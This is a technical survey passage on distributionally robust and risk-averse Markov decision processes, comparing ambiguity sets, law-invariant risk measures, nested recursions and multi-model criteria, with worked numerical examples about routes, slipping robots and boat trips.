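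In Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust MDP, the transition probabilities are themselves random, and the planner knows only that their distribution lies in an ambiguity set. For example, a robot's slip probability might be 0.02 on firm ground and 0.08 on loose ground, with an uncertain chance of each. Grand-Clément proves that only the average transition probabilities matter if the probabilities are redrawn at every step, independently for each state, and the planner never sees the draw. If firm and loose ground are equally likely, the planner can treat the slip probability as a fixed 0.05. The problem therefore reduces to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains every possible average, provided that this set is closed and convex. The reduction fails if the ground type is drawn once and stays the same for the whole trip.

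Later papers allowed richer ambiguity sets. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extended the method while keeping a backward recursion, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) combined limits on moments with limits on statistical distance.

### Which ambiguity sets a risk measure can reproduce

CVaR, EVaR and the other standard measures are law-invariant, so they depend only on the nominal distribution of the cost. Only some ambiguity sets always give the same values as such a measure. In the table, p is the nominal model, q is an alternative and r is the size of the set.

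| Ambiguity set | Condition on q | New outcomes allowed? | Same as a law-invariant measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every ω | No | Yes, CVaR |
| KL | Σ q log(q/p) ≤ r | No | Yes, EVaR |
| Pearson chi-squared | Σ (q − p)²/p ≤ r | No | Yes |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|q − p\| ≤ r | Yes | Only without new outcomes |
| Likelihood | Σ p log(p/q) ≤ r | Yes | Only without new outcomes |
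| Neyman chi-squared | Σ (q − p)²/q ≤ r | Yes | Only without new outcomes |
| Wasserstein | Average distance moved ≤ r | Yes | Not in general |
| Moments | E_q[f(ω)] lies in a given range | Yes | Not in general |

The density-ratio, KL and Pearson sets limit only the ratios q(ω)/p(ω). Suppose an opponent multiplies the probabilities of several outcomes with the same cost by different ratios. Replacing those ratios with their average leaves the expected cost unchanged and can't increase the divergence, which is convex. The opponent can therefore do just as well with one ratio for each level of cost. The divergence and the expected cost then depend only on the nominal distribution of the cost, so the worst case does too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, links divergence sets to a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents, which includes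 CVaR.

A new outcome is one with a nominal probability of zero. Under the KL and Pearson conditions, giving it any probability at all makes the divergence infinite. The total variation, likelihood and Neyman conditions put only a finite price on each unit of probability that moves there. With total variation, the opponent takes a probability of r from the cheapest outcomes and gives it to the costliest one, so the worst expected cost is

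r × (highest cost) + (1 − r) × (CVaR at level 1 − r).

This risk criterion is law-invariant if "highest cost" means the highest cost that the nominal model allows. Otherwise it depends on a cost outside the nominal distribution. Many researchers follow a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues in excluding, by definition, outcomes that the nominal model does not allow. They do so because the problem to solve is then finite when the nominal model has finitely many outcomes.

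Moment sets can fail to match a law-invariant risk measure for another reason, even when they add no new outcomes. Suppose demand is 1, 2 or 3, each with nominal probability 1/3, and the planner is sure only that the mean is 2. One plan costs 10, 20 or 30 at these levels of demand, and another costs 20, 10 or 30. Both plans have the same nominal distribution of cost, so a law-invariant measure must give them the same value. But the first plan has an expected cost of 20 under every distribution with mean 2, while the second plan's expected cost rises to 25 if demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability.

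The Wasserstein distance between two models is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a vehicle's nominal model predicts that it will stay exactly on its track. One track passes 1 metre from a wall, another passes 0.2 metres from it, and a collision costs 40. Neither track can lead to a collision under the nominal model, so a law-invariant risk measure gives both the same value. If the allowed average displacement is 0.05 metres, an opponent can move 5% of the probability from the distant track to the wall, or 25% from the near one. The worst expected collision cost is therefore 2 for the distant track and 10 for the near one.

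*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) makes the contrast precise by writing divergence sets as transport problems too. Its formula for these sets puts an infinite penalty on moving probability from one outcome to another and a finite penalty only on changing an outcome's weight.

### Outcomes missing from the model

In the planner's nominal model of the two-route example, route A always costs 10, and route B usually costs 6 but costs 60 with probability 0.05. Suppose the road on route A may close, which would raise its cost to 100, and the model leaves this out. Every law-invariant measure in this reference gives route A a value of 10 at every setting. Even the worst-case measure gives 10, because it covers only outcomes that are possible under the nominal model.

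Risk aversion can then lead to a worse choice. A planner who minimises expected cost takes B, with an expected cost of 8.7, while one who uses CVaR at level 0.2 takes A. If the model is right about B, and A closes with probability 0.1, the cautious planner's true expected cost is 19, more than twice that of the planner who ignored risk. The cautious planner chose A because the model included the risks on B but left out the risk that A would close.

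A simplification can have the same effect as an omission. If an engineer replaces route B's two outcomes with their average, 8.7, the expected cost does not change, but all the protection disappears, and even the most risk-averse planner would now take B. Modellers often replace a variable quantity with its mean to make a problem easier to solve. This is harmless under expected cost with linear effects, but it removes the variation, which is the only information a risk criterion can use to protect against model error.

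One remedy is to add noise to the nominal model. The planner puts the closure on the list of outcomes, gives it a small probability ε, and then applies the risk measure as before. This is easy, but the result may depend heavily on a number that the planner has more or less made up:

| Nominal closure probability ε | Highest closure probability, CVaR at level 0.2 | Value of A | Highest closure probability, EVaR at level 0.2 | Value of A |
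|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 10.0 | 0.147 | 23.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 10.5 | 0.324 | 39.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 14.5 | 0.499 | 54.9 |

CVaR multiplies ε by five, so a planner who sets ε too low gets almost no protection. EVaR is less sensitive to ε, but it jumps once the model includes the closure at all. Even a one-in-a-million closure more than doubles the value of A. If a planner uses EVaR and adds every conceivable accident to the model, each with a tiny probability, these accidents may dominate the criterion.

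Another remedy is an explicit ambiguity set that allows new outcomes. With total variation and r = 0.05, route A's worst expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, and route B's is 11.4, so the planner takes B. The planner doesn't need a nominal probability of closure, but must still include closure as a possible outcome and specify its cost.

A planner can sometimes use data to set the size of the set. The likelihood set contains every distribution under which the observed data have at least a chosen likelihood. Suppose the road was open on all 60 days in the planner's records. If the planner accepts any closure probability that makes this record at least one twentieth as likely as a closure probability of zero would, the highest such probability is 1 − (1/20)^(1/60), or 0.049, and the value of A is 14.4. The KL set, whose condition has p and q exchanged, gives a closure probability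 of zero at every radius. The order of p and q therefore determines whether the planner gets any protection against events absent from the data.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives methods for solving the resulting problem with several such sets, including those that limit the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. These methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

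The drawback of total variation is that it treats all new outcomes alike. In the vehicle example, it would allow the same collision probability on both tracks, even though a small error in position is enough to cause a collision on only one of them. Chow and colleagues' grid test, which moved obstacles to neighbouring cells, involved errors of this local kind, so a Wasserstein set describes them better. The worst expected cost over such a set is

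min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_p[ max over z of (Z(z) − λd(z, ω)) ] },

where d is the distance between outcomes. For every nominal outcome ω, the planner has to search for the most damaging outcome z nearby. That can be a hard problem in itself when outcomes have many dimensions. The planner also has to choose d, and distance in metres may be a poor guide to which errors are plausible. A lane marking and a kerb may be close together, for instance, although the vehicle's sensors never confuse them.

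### Protection where the model predicts variation

Route A is an extreme case of a general pattern. For a KL set of size r, the worst expected cost is the minimum over θ > 0 of

(1/θ) log E_p[exp(θZ)] + r/θ.

When θ is small, the first term is close to E_p[Z] + θVar_p(Z)/2. The sum θVar_p(Z)/2 + r/θ is smallest at θ = √(2r/Var_p(Z)). Substituting this value gives

worst expected cost ≈ E_p[Z] + √(2r Var_p(Z)).

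For small sets, the added protection is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost under the nominal model. Route B's cost has a variance of 138.5. With r = 0.001, the formula adds 0.53 to the expected cost, compared with an exact figure of 0.54. With r = 0.01, it adds 1.66, compared with 1.82. For route A, both figures are zero at every r.

The Pearson set gives a similar result without approximation. The change in expected cost is E_p[(ξ − 1)(Z − E_p[Z])], where ξ is the ratio q/p. This is at most √(r Var_p(Z)) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An opponent attains the bound by making ξ − 1 proportional to Z − E_p[Z], which is possible as long as ξ never becomes negative.

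Neither formula accounts for how well the planner knows the probabilities. As with the bridge closures and the slips, a well-recorded risk gets the same margin as a guessed one, and a quantity that the planner modelled as constant for lack of data gets no margin. Basing the margin on predicted variation is reasonable when large variation and large model error tend to occur together. This happens when the planner estimates the mean of a noisy quantity from a few samples. The sample mean then has an error proportional to the standard deviation, so the formula adds about the right kind of margin. The method is much less reasonable for structural errors, such as a missing variable or constraint.

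### Errors in the costs

Both risk measures and ambiguity sets usually assume that the costs themselves are right. In their distributionally robust model, Bäuerle and Glauner explicitly treat the transition and cost functions as known, arguing that these typically describe a technical process or an economic calculation. That may be true of a tax schedule, but it is doubtful for the cost of an injury or of a customer's lost goodwill.

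Suppose the toll on route A is higher than the planner thinks, so that the route costs 14 instead of 10. No risk measure applied to the nominal cost can account for this error, since the nominal cost is a constant 10. On route B, a risk measure may give some protection against a wrong cost by luck. If a slip costs 150 instead of 60, the true expected cost is 13.2. CVaR computed with the wrong costs reaches 13.2 at level 0.375, where it allows for a slip probability of up to 0.133. The planner is then protected against the wrong slip cost only because the criterion also allows for a wrong probability. If the cost and the probability are both wrong, the same margin has to cover both errors.

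The direct remedy is a separate uncertainty set for costs. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, use this method in a planner that searches a tree of simulated futures. Stated in costs, their recursion is

V(x) = min over a of { C*(x, a) + γ max over q of Σ q(x′)V(x′) },

where C*(x, a) is the worst expected immediate cost over one ambiguity set, and q ranges over another set for the next state. Each set has its own size, so doubts about prices and doubts about dynamics no longer compete for the same allowance. They consider total variation, KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein sets for both. The choice matters for the same reason as before. A KL or Pearson set around a cost that the model treats as certain contains only that cost, so the planner needs a Wasserstein set or a simple interval to allow for the higher toll.

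This remedy takes little computation if the planner sets limits separately for each state and action. But if the cost also depends on the next state and the errors for different actions are linked, Grand-Clément shows that merely evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, even when the uncertainty sets are convex and separate for each state. The problem remains tractable under the same conditions if the uncertain costs depend only on the current state and action. The remedy also does not protect against consequences the planner has not thought of, because someone has to decide which costs may be wrong and by how much.

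### One unknown parameter behind every step

A single wrong parameter often affects a whole trajectory, and static criteria tend to underestimate the effect on long tasks. Over n independent steps, the variance of the total cost is n times that of one step, so the protection a static criterion adds grows in proportion to √n, while the effect of a persistent error grows in proportion to n. Suppose the robot's true slip probability is 0.25 but the model uses 0.05. The true expected number of slips in 1,000 steps is 250, and static CVaR computed from the model reaches that number only at a level of about 10⁻⁹⁹, which no planner would choose to express risk aversion.

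Nested CVaR at level 0.2 gives 250 exactly, but it has the opposite fault when a change in the same parameter lowers the cost at one step and raises it at another. Suppose a boat trip has two legs. An east wind adds a cost of 10 on the first leg, and a west wind adds a cost of 10 on the second. On each leg, independently, the wind is from the east with probability p and otherwise from the west. The nominal p is 0.5, but the true value could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected cost of the trip is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for every p, so uncertainty about p does not affect it.

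To allow a probability of 0.7 on each leg, the planner needs CVaR at level 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. Nested CVaR then puts most of the probability on east winds for the first leg and on west winds for the second, which gives the trip a value of 14. Static CVaR at the same level gives 13.5. A planner who uses either would take a sheltered route valued at 12 to avoid an error that can do no harm.

The remedy is an uncertainty set that contains one model for each value of p and does not allow p to change between legs. With only one uncertain parameter, a fixed policy is simple to evaluate, since the planner can compute its expected cost for a range of values and take the largest. Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst value of p depends on the whole trip and the usual recursion fails. Ho and colleagues note that for general uncertainty sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard,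 and the best policies may have to be randomised and depend on the history.

Memory helps because the planner can learn a fixed parameter. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) determined in which of 36 combinations of what the planner and the opponent may do the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer. In their counterexamples, the planner can use early steps to find out which model the opponent has fixed. They also propose a policy that learns in this way and approaches the best possible performance as the discount factor approaches 1. Its guarantee is therefore of little use for short tasks or where exploration is dangerous. A planner with a prior over p can instead weight the possible values of p by their probabilities.

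A compromise is to link only some of the errors. In the factor models that Grand-Clément reviews, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions:

P(·|x, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(x, a) wᵢ.

In a factor model, the weights uᵢ are fixed and each wᵢ lies in its own uncertainty set, so an error in one wᵢ affects every state and action that uses it. These problems can still be solved recursively when costs do not depend on the next state, but are NP-hard in general when they do. The model suits several machines that share a repair process, but not the boat, because its two legs lead to different places and so can't share a distribution of next states.

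Nested measures do better against hidden variables. If the true process depends on something the planner neither observes nor models, such as the temperature of the ground, the transition probabilities will seem to change with the history. Wang and colleagues recommend an opponent with a memory for this case. They prove that when the set of possible transition probabilities is separate for each state and action, the robust Bellman equation is the same whether or not the opponent has a memory. A nested coherent measure therefore guards against a hidden variable without any change to the equation, as long as the variable never moves a transition probability outside the stated limits.

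### Different protection for different policies

With a static criterion, the envelope surrounds each policy's trajectory distribution under the nominal model. Two policies that depend on the same uncertain fact can therefore get different amounts of protection against the model being wrong about it.

Suppose a robot can cross one patch of ice, where a slip carries a penalty of 10, or take a longer path over ten patches, with a penalty of 1 per slip and a fixed penalty of 0.5. The nominal slip probability is 0.05 on every patch. If the true probability is s on every patch, the expected penalty is 10s on the short path and 10s + 0.5 on the long one. A planner who doubts only the value of s should take the short path, because its expected penalty is 0.5 lower for any s.

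| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal expected cost | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Static CVaR at level 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.99 |
| Slip probability behind the static value | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Nested CVaR at level 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Expected cost if s = 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Static CVaR leads the planner to take the long path. This is sensible for someone who dislikes noise, since ten small risks partly cancel out. But it is a mistake as protection against a wrong slip probability, because the comparison effectively uses a higher slip probability on the short path than on the long one. EVaR at level 0.2 widens the gap, with values of about 7.3 for the short path and 2.6 for the long one.

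The planner could avoid this by defining one envelope over a common list of random draws, with one draw for each patch. But for static CVaR, that would change only the description. The envelope would contain models in which the single patch has a slip probability of 0.25 and others in which all ten patches have about 0.149, but none in which every patch has 0.25.

The remedy is to set limits on the uncertain quantity itself, in this case the slip probability of a patch of ice, and to use the same limits for every policy. Nested CVaR does this in the example because each patch is one step. It would fail if the model of one path used a step per patch and the model of the other used a single step for the whole crossing, so the planner also has to divide time in the same way for all policies. The drawbacks are that the criterion is no longer law invariant and that it may be too cautious because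 it treats the patches' errors as unrelated.

### When the two problems are the same

For a single decision, solving any distributionally robust problem means minimising a coherent risk measure, the largest expected cost over the ambiguity set. This holds only if the set is the same for every action and the list of outcomes includes everything the set allows. A planner who can choose any envelope can therefore cover route A's closure. The limits described above apply to planners who choose from the usual law-invariant measures and take the list of outcomes from the nominal model.

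Under Bäuerle and Glauner's condition for a law-invariant set, every distribution in the set must reweight the nominal outcomes, and if the set contains one list of ratios, it must also contain every other list with the same nominal distribution. The opponent can therefore raise the probability of any event as much as that of any other event with the same nominal probability. If the set also has a member whose ratios are at least as spread out, in the convex order, as those of any other member, the measure is a weighted average of CVaRs or a continuous version of one. Their proof assumes a continuous probability space, which a planner with finitely many outcomes can create by adding an irrelevant random draw to the model.

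In sequential problems, nested coherent risk and distributionally robust control are the same problem when the opponent chooses the next state's distribution separately for every state and action. The same is true of Xu and Mannor's version if its set of average transition probabilities has this form. The equivalence fails when the ambiguity set links the actions available in one state. Suppose two roads each have a nominal cost of 10, and the planner believes that roadworks may add 8 to the expected cost of one of them but not both. A nested measure gives each road a value of 18. If the planner chooses a road by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent must place the roadworks before the toss, the worst expected cost is 14. Ho and colleagues' sets give all the actions in a state a shared error budget, so the best policy may be a random one.

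A static measure of the total cost corresponds to a different problem, in which the opponent reweights whole trajectories and may use their entire history. A nested measure usually doesn't correspond to a fixed set of disturbance distributions either. Bäuerle and Glauner point out in their work on recursive risk measures that the set of possible distributions for the whole process depends on the policy, because the opponent reacts to states and actions.

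An important exception can arise when the state is a single number, a larger disturbance always leads to a higher state, and a higher state is always at least as costly. If the planner also uses CVaR or a weighted average of CVaRs at each step, one pessimistic distribution of the disturbance is the worst for every state, action and policy. Nested risk, distributionally robust control and a coherent measure of the total cost then all give the same answer, which the planner can find by solving an ordinary MDP with that distribution.

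For example, if a machine gains 0, 1 or 2 units of wear per period with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and more wear is never an advantage, then CVaR at level 0.2 amounts to planning for 1 unit with probability 0.75 and 2 units with probability 0.25. An engineer can check those figures against maintenance records. In stock control, the distribution to plan for is not fixed, because the current stock level determines whether high or low demand is the costly error.

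## Risk aversion over a distribution of candidate models

A planner who can describe their uncertainty about the model in some detail can separate it from noise from the start. The planner lists candidate transition models, assigns each a probability, computes the expected cost under each, and applies a risk measure only across the models.

Formally, the transition model P is itself random, and the planner solves

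min over policies of ρ(E[Z | P]),

where Z is the total discounted cost and ρ acts only on the variation in P. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément, Petrik, Jordan and Durmus call this an ambiguity-averse MDP. The probabilities of the models may come from expert judgement or Bayesian inference, or the planner may simply weight all candidates equally.

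### Average, percentile, tail and worst case

In the two-route example, route A always costs 10 and route B costs 6, or 60 if the robot slips. Suppose the slip probability on B may be 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25, and the planner gives these values probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected cost of B is then 7.08, 8.7, 11.4 or 19.5. Several established planning methods differ only in how they summarise these four numbers:

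| Risk measure across models | Usual name | Value of route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average-case or multi-model planning | 9.67 | B |
| 80th percentile | Percentile optimisation | 11.4 | A |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | Soft-robust planning | 15.45 | A |
| Worst case | Robust planning | 19.5 | A |

The percentile is easy to explain: the planner is at least 80% sure that the expected cost of B is no more than 11.4. But it ignores how bad the remaining models are. If the highest slip probability were 1 instead of 0.25, the percentile would still be 11.4, while the CVaR would rise to 35.7. The worst case has the opposite fault, because it gives the same answer whether the worst model has a probability of 0.1 or one in a million. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik proposed a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR, which comes to 12.56 here with equal weights. (Some researchers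 also use "soft-robust" for average-case planning.)

None of these values includes an allowance for noise. If long experience showed that the slip probability was exactly 0.068, its current mean, all four would become 9.67. The CVaR at level 0.2 of the cost itself, under the mean model, is 24.4 and would not change.

In a sequential problem, the planner must also decide whether to treat the unknown model as fixed for the whole run or redrawn independently at every step. An error in an estimate is normally fixed, while redrawing suits conditions that change too fast to learn. Average-case planning only requires solving an ordinary MDP with the mean transition probabilities if the model is redrawn, but Le Tallec proved in 2007 that it is NP-hard if the model is fixed, even with two equally likely models. Under either assumption, percentile optimisation is NP-hard, and worst-case planning is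 tractable if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.

### When the state-by-state recursion fails

The natural Bellman equation for a fixed policy would be

V(x) = ρ(C(x) + γ Σ P(x′|x)V(x′)),

where C and P are the costs and transition probabilities under that policy. If such equations hold for both evaluation and optimisation, and ρ is monotone and translation invariant, there is an optimal policy that uses only the current state. Repeated application of the recursion finds it, with the error in the values shrinking by a factor of at least γ each time.

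Benyamine and colleagues show with a two-state example that the equation can fail even for the plain average. In terms of costs, suppose a fault costs 1 in each period until it clears. It persists from one period to the next with probability X, which never changes but could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. The discount factor is 1/2. For a known X, the expected total cost is

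1 + X/2 + X²/4 + … = 1/(1 − X/2),

and the average of this over X is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. Putting that value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation should return it. It returns 1 + ½ × ½ × 2 log 2 = 1 + (log 2)/2, or about 1.347.

The recursion goes wrong because it keeps using the original mean of X, 1/2. A fault that has lasted one period is evidence that X is high, and the mean of X given that evidence is 2/3. If X were redrawn every period, a fault's persistence would not be evidence about the next X, and the true value would be 4/3, which does satisfy the equation.

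The main theorem shows how few risk measures avoid such failures. It covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the transition probabilities of different states are independent and the set of possible models is convex. The measure ρ must be monotone, must not be constant, and must be law-invariant, which here means that it depends only on how the expected cost is distributed across the models. Suppose the Bellman equations hold in every such problem, either for evaluating every policy that uses only the current state or for the optimal values. Then:

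- If the model is fixed, ρ is the best case or the worst case.
- If the model is redrawn at each step, ρ is the best case, the worst case or the expected value.

The converse also holds, so a measure that passes the test for evaluation passes it for optimisation too. Using one measure in the objective and another in the recursion does not help, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that the two must be the same.

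The theorem excludes percentiles, EVaR, the entropic measure and CVaR at every level strictly between 0 and 1. It is more restrictive than the corresponding result on time consistency for a known model, which allows the entropic family.

### Why nothing lies between the average and the worst case

The proof builds one small problem in which the planner has no choices. From the start, the process goes left with probability L and right otherwise. The expected cost still to come is X on the left and Y on the right. All three quantities are uncertain and independent. The Bellman equation then requires

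ρ(γ(LX + (1 − L)Y)) = ρ(γ(Lρ(X) + (1 − L)ρ(Y))).

This implies that the risk of a constant is the constant itself. Setting L = 1 then shows that ρ scales with the cost, and setting L = ½ shows that the risk of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their risks.

The scaling property rules out the entropic measure, and additivity rules out CVaR. For example, if X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a CVaR of 0.9 at level 0.2, but their sum has a CVaR of 1.58, below the 1.8 that additivity requires. Errors in two unrelated parts of a problem partly cancel in its total value, and a recursion that computes the risk of each part separately does not account for this.

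Benyamine and colleagues use a theorem that Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz published in 2024 to exclude all other measures. The theorem states that a monotone, law-invariant measure that is additive in this way and leaves constants unchanged must be a weighted average of entropic measures, with θ anywhere from minus infinity to infinity. (A negative θ represents a liking for risk.) Multiplying the cost by a positive constant c has the same effect on an entropic measure as multiplying θ by c and then multiplying the result by c. Since ρ scales with the cost, the weights must stay the same when every θ is multiplied by any positive factor. If a range of finite, non-zero values had positive weight, multiplying by different factors would produce infinitely many separate ranges with that same weight, which is impossible because the weights sum to 1. All the weight must therefore be on minus infinity,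 zero and infinity, which correspond to the best case, the mean and the worst case.

Mixtures of these three do not satisfy the equation above. Setting Y = 0 in it gives ρ(LX) = ρ(L)ρ(X) for independent, non-negative L and X. Under a measure that is half the mean and half the worst case, L and X each have a risk of 0.75 if both are uniform between 0 and 1, so the product of their risks is 0.5625. But LX has a mean of 0.25 and a maximum of 1, so its risk is 0.625. Similar calculations rule out every other mixture, and the fault example rules out the mean when the model is fixed.

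A companion theorem drops monotonicity and instead requires ρ to change only slightly when the quantiles of the distribution change slightly. Additivity and scaling imply that X has the same risk as the average of n independent copies of X. That average approaches the mean of X as n grows, so ρ must be the expected value. The expected value is therefore the only measure left when models are redrawn, and no measure is left when the model is fixed.

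### Planning without that recursion

The theorem concerns recursions that hold in every problem of the class and assign one value to each ordinary state. It does not prevent a planner from adding information to the state. In the example of the fault, it is enough to record how many periods t the fault has lasted. The mean of X is then (t + 1)/(t + 2), and the recursion

V(t) = 1 + ½ × (t + 1)/(t + 2) × V(t + 1)

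gives V(0) = 2 log 2, the correct value. In general, the extra information is the planner's current probability for each model, which can make the state space enormous. This repairs the average case. Benyamine and colleagues leave open whether an enlarged state would do the same for CVaR or percentiles across models.

One can also give up law invariance and apply the risk measure across models again at every step. For the fault, this nested version of CVaR at level 0.2 amounts to planning for X = 0.9 and gives a value of 1.818. Applying CVaR once, to the expected total cost, gives 1.823. The two values are close because a single unknown affects the cost in the same direction at every step.

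A nested risk measure can give a very different value from one applied once across models. The two-leg boat trip has an expected cost of 10 whatever the probability p of an east wind, so any sensible measure applied once across models gives 10. If p is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, nested CVaR at level 0.2 assigns probability 0.66 to an east wind on the first leg and 0.66 to a west wind on the second, which gives a cost of 13.2.

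The planner can also adjust the policy's parameters by gradient steps on ρ(E[Z | P]), without computing the risk-adjusted value recursively. Methods that train across many simulators do this in effect. But the best policy may depend on the history, in which case a search among policies that use only the current state will miss it. For the average case, Su connected gradient methods to dynamic programming. The resulting algorithm changes the weights on the models from round to round. The policy never gets worse, but it may end at a local optimum.

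### One measure for noise and another for model doubt

Everything so far in this approach takes the plain expected cost within each model, so it ignores noise completely. That suits the catalogue company but not an investor with one portfolio. The obvious extension has two layers:

ρ_outer(ρ_inner(Z | P)).

The inner measure summarises the noise under each model, and the outer one summarises the results across models.

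The robot makes ten steps, and each slip has a cost of 1. Suppose the slip probability is the same at every step but unknown, and is 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.25 with probability 0.2. The expected number of slips is 0.5. The table gives the value with and without an entropic risk measure (θ = 1) in each layer.

| | Expected value across models | Entropic across models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value within each model | 0.50 | 1.17 |
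| Entropic within each model | 0.71 | 2.07 |

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) applies the same entropic risk measure to uncertainty about the model and to randomness in the cost under each model. The outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, leaving a single entropic measure of the total cost, with the model treated as one more random quantity. The paper proves that the problem has an exact recursion if the model is redrawn at every step. With discount factor γ, the risk parameter θ falls to θγᵗ after t steps. There is an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state and the time.

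The problem is harder for a planner averse only to model uncertainty than for one equally averse to noise and model uncertainty. The first planner takes an expected value over the noise within each model and applies an entropic risk measure across models. A theorem by Benyamine and colleagues rules out the ordinary recursion for this combination, even when models are redrawn.

But Hau and colleagues also show that their objective equals the entropic risk under the mean transition probabilities. A planner who is certain that the slip probability is 0.05 therefore behaves the same as one who thinks it is either zero or 0.25, with a mean of 0.05. Both value the ten steps at 0.82. The figure of 2.07 in the table arises only because the model is fixed, so the same error recurs at every step and does not average out. Redrawing the model at each step removes this kind of error and leaves only ordinary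 noise. Hau and colleagues chose to redraw the model because it makes optimisation easier, and left fixed models for later work.

They also give a version with EVaR, but it still lacks this distinction because every intermediate entropic problem uses only the mean model.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, allow the two measures to differ. Their motivating example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The policymaker could pool the candidate distributions and calculate the average income of the poorest 5% of the pool, or could calculate that average under each candidate separately and then take the mean of the lowest half of the results.

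Suppose two candidates are equally likely. Under one, half of the poorest 5% earn 4,000 and half earn 20,000, an average of 12,000. Under the other, they all earn 8,000. Everyone else earns more than 20,000 under both. Pooling gives 10,000, which is not the average under either candidate. The two-layer calculation gives 8,000, the average under the worse one.

The policymaker could try to match this result by applying CVaR to the pool at a single stricter level. Applying CVaR at level 0.5 across models and 0.05 within them is never more cautious than applying it to the pool at the product of those levels, 0.025. Here the pooled calculation gives 6,000, because the worst 2.5% of the pool includes the people on 4,000, even though they belong to the better of the two distributions. Some level between 0.025 and 0.05 would give 8,000, but that level would depend on the candidate models.

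For sequential problems, Han and colleagues apply both measures at every step:

V(x) = min over a of ρ_outer(ρ_inner(C(x, a) + γV(X′) | P)).

Both risk measures, the outer and the inner, must be coherent. Either can be the expected value, which makes the method risk-neutral towards uncertainty about the model (outer measure) or towards noise (inner measure). The algorithm alternates between updating the probabilities of the models from observed transitions and recomputing the values. It estimates the two-layer risk by combining random sampling with convex optimisation.

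Like any nested method, this one can guard against errors at different steps that contradict each other, as in the boat example. Its protection also fades as data accumulate, because the distribution over models narrows to a point and the outer measure then has no effect. This is appropriate if the policy will run in the system that produced the data, but the protection fades even if the policy will run in a different system, where more training data do not reduce uncertainty about how the two systems differ.

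### When no candidate is right

A distribution over candidate models, however wide, assumes that one of them is true. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues drop that assumption by using a criterion that also considers other models and penalises each by its distance from the nearest candidate. They call the candidates structured models and the others unstructured models. The unstructured models serve only to test how badly things could go if every candidate is wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018) had already drawn a similar distinction, without using those terms, in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

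If the penalty is the KL divergence divided by θ, and the planner has no separate dislike of noise, the criterion in terms of costs is

max over q in Q of (1/θ) log E_q[exp(θZ)],

where Q is the set of candidates. This is a two-layer criterion with the worst case outside and an entropic measure inside, which here expresses doubt about each candidate instead of dislike of noise.

Suppose the candidates for the slip probability on route B are 0.05 and 0.10. A planner who assumes the worse candidate assigns B a value of 11.4. With θ = 0.01 the value is 12.9, and the extra 1.5 is an allowance for the possibility that both candidates are wrong. In the terminology of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, the first planner is neutral towards misspecification. Robust MDPs in general are neutral in the same sense, because planning for the worst model in the uncertainty set makes no allowance for models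 outside it.

The axioms behind the criterion describe two rankings of the options. The first is a considered judgement, in which one option is better than another only if it is better under every candidate after allowing for that candidate's possible error. This leaves many pairs undecided. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it has to rank every pair. A rule of caution connects the two rankings. The planner prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain one unless the uncertain one ranks higher in the considered judgement. Because of this rule, the criterion takes the worst case over Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also derive a more general criterion, which includes a Bayesian version for planners who would rather weight the candidates by probability.

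One axiom is hard to accept for a planner worried about omissions. It requires the planner to be indifferent between two options that have the same outcome with certainty under every candidate. If no candidate includes the possible closure of route A, the planner must treat that route as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of 10, as with a law-invariant risk measure.

The theory is also of limited use for sequential decisions. In their investment example, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues have the planner commit to a complete plan at the start, and they say they chose this set-up to avoid questions of consistency over time.

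### One criterion or two

Separate measures are most useful in practice when the planner expects to learn. Suppose the planner in the route example does not mind noise and uses CVaR at level 0.2 across the four slip probabilities. B then has a value of 15.45. A single CVaR applied to the cost under the mean model gives the same value at level 0.389, so a shaped criterion works equally well for this one decision.

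Suppose a test robot makes 20 trips on B without slipping. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the worst model from 0.1 to 0.0008 and the mean slip probability from 0.068 to 0.033. The planner with a measure across models now values B at 9.57 and switches to it. A planner who keeps the single criterion at level 0.389 values B at 10.6 and stays on A. The second planner would have to change the level to 0.502 to match the first, but the single criterion includes no rule for making that change.

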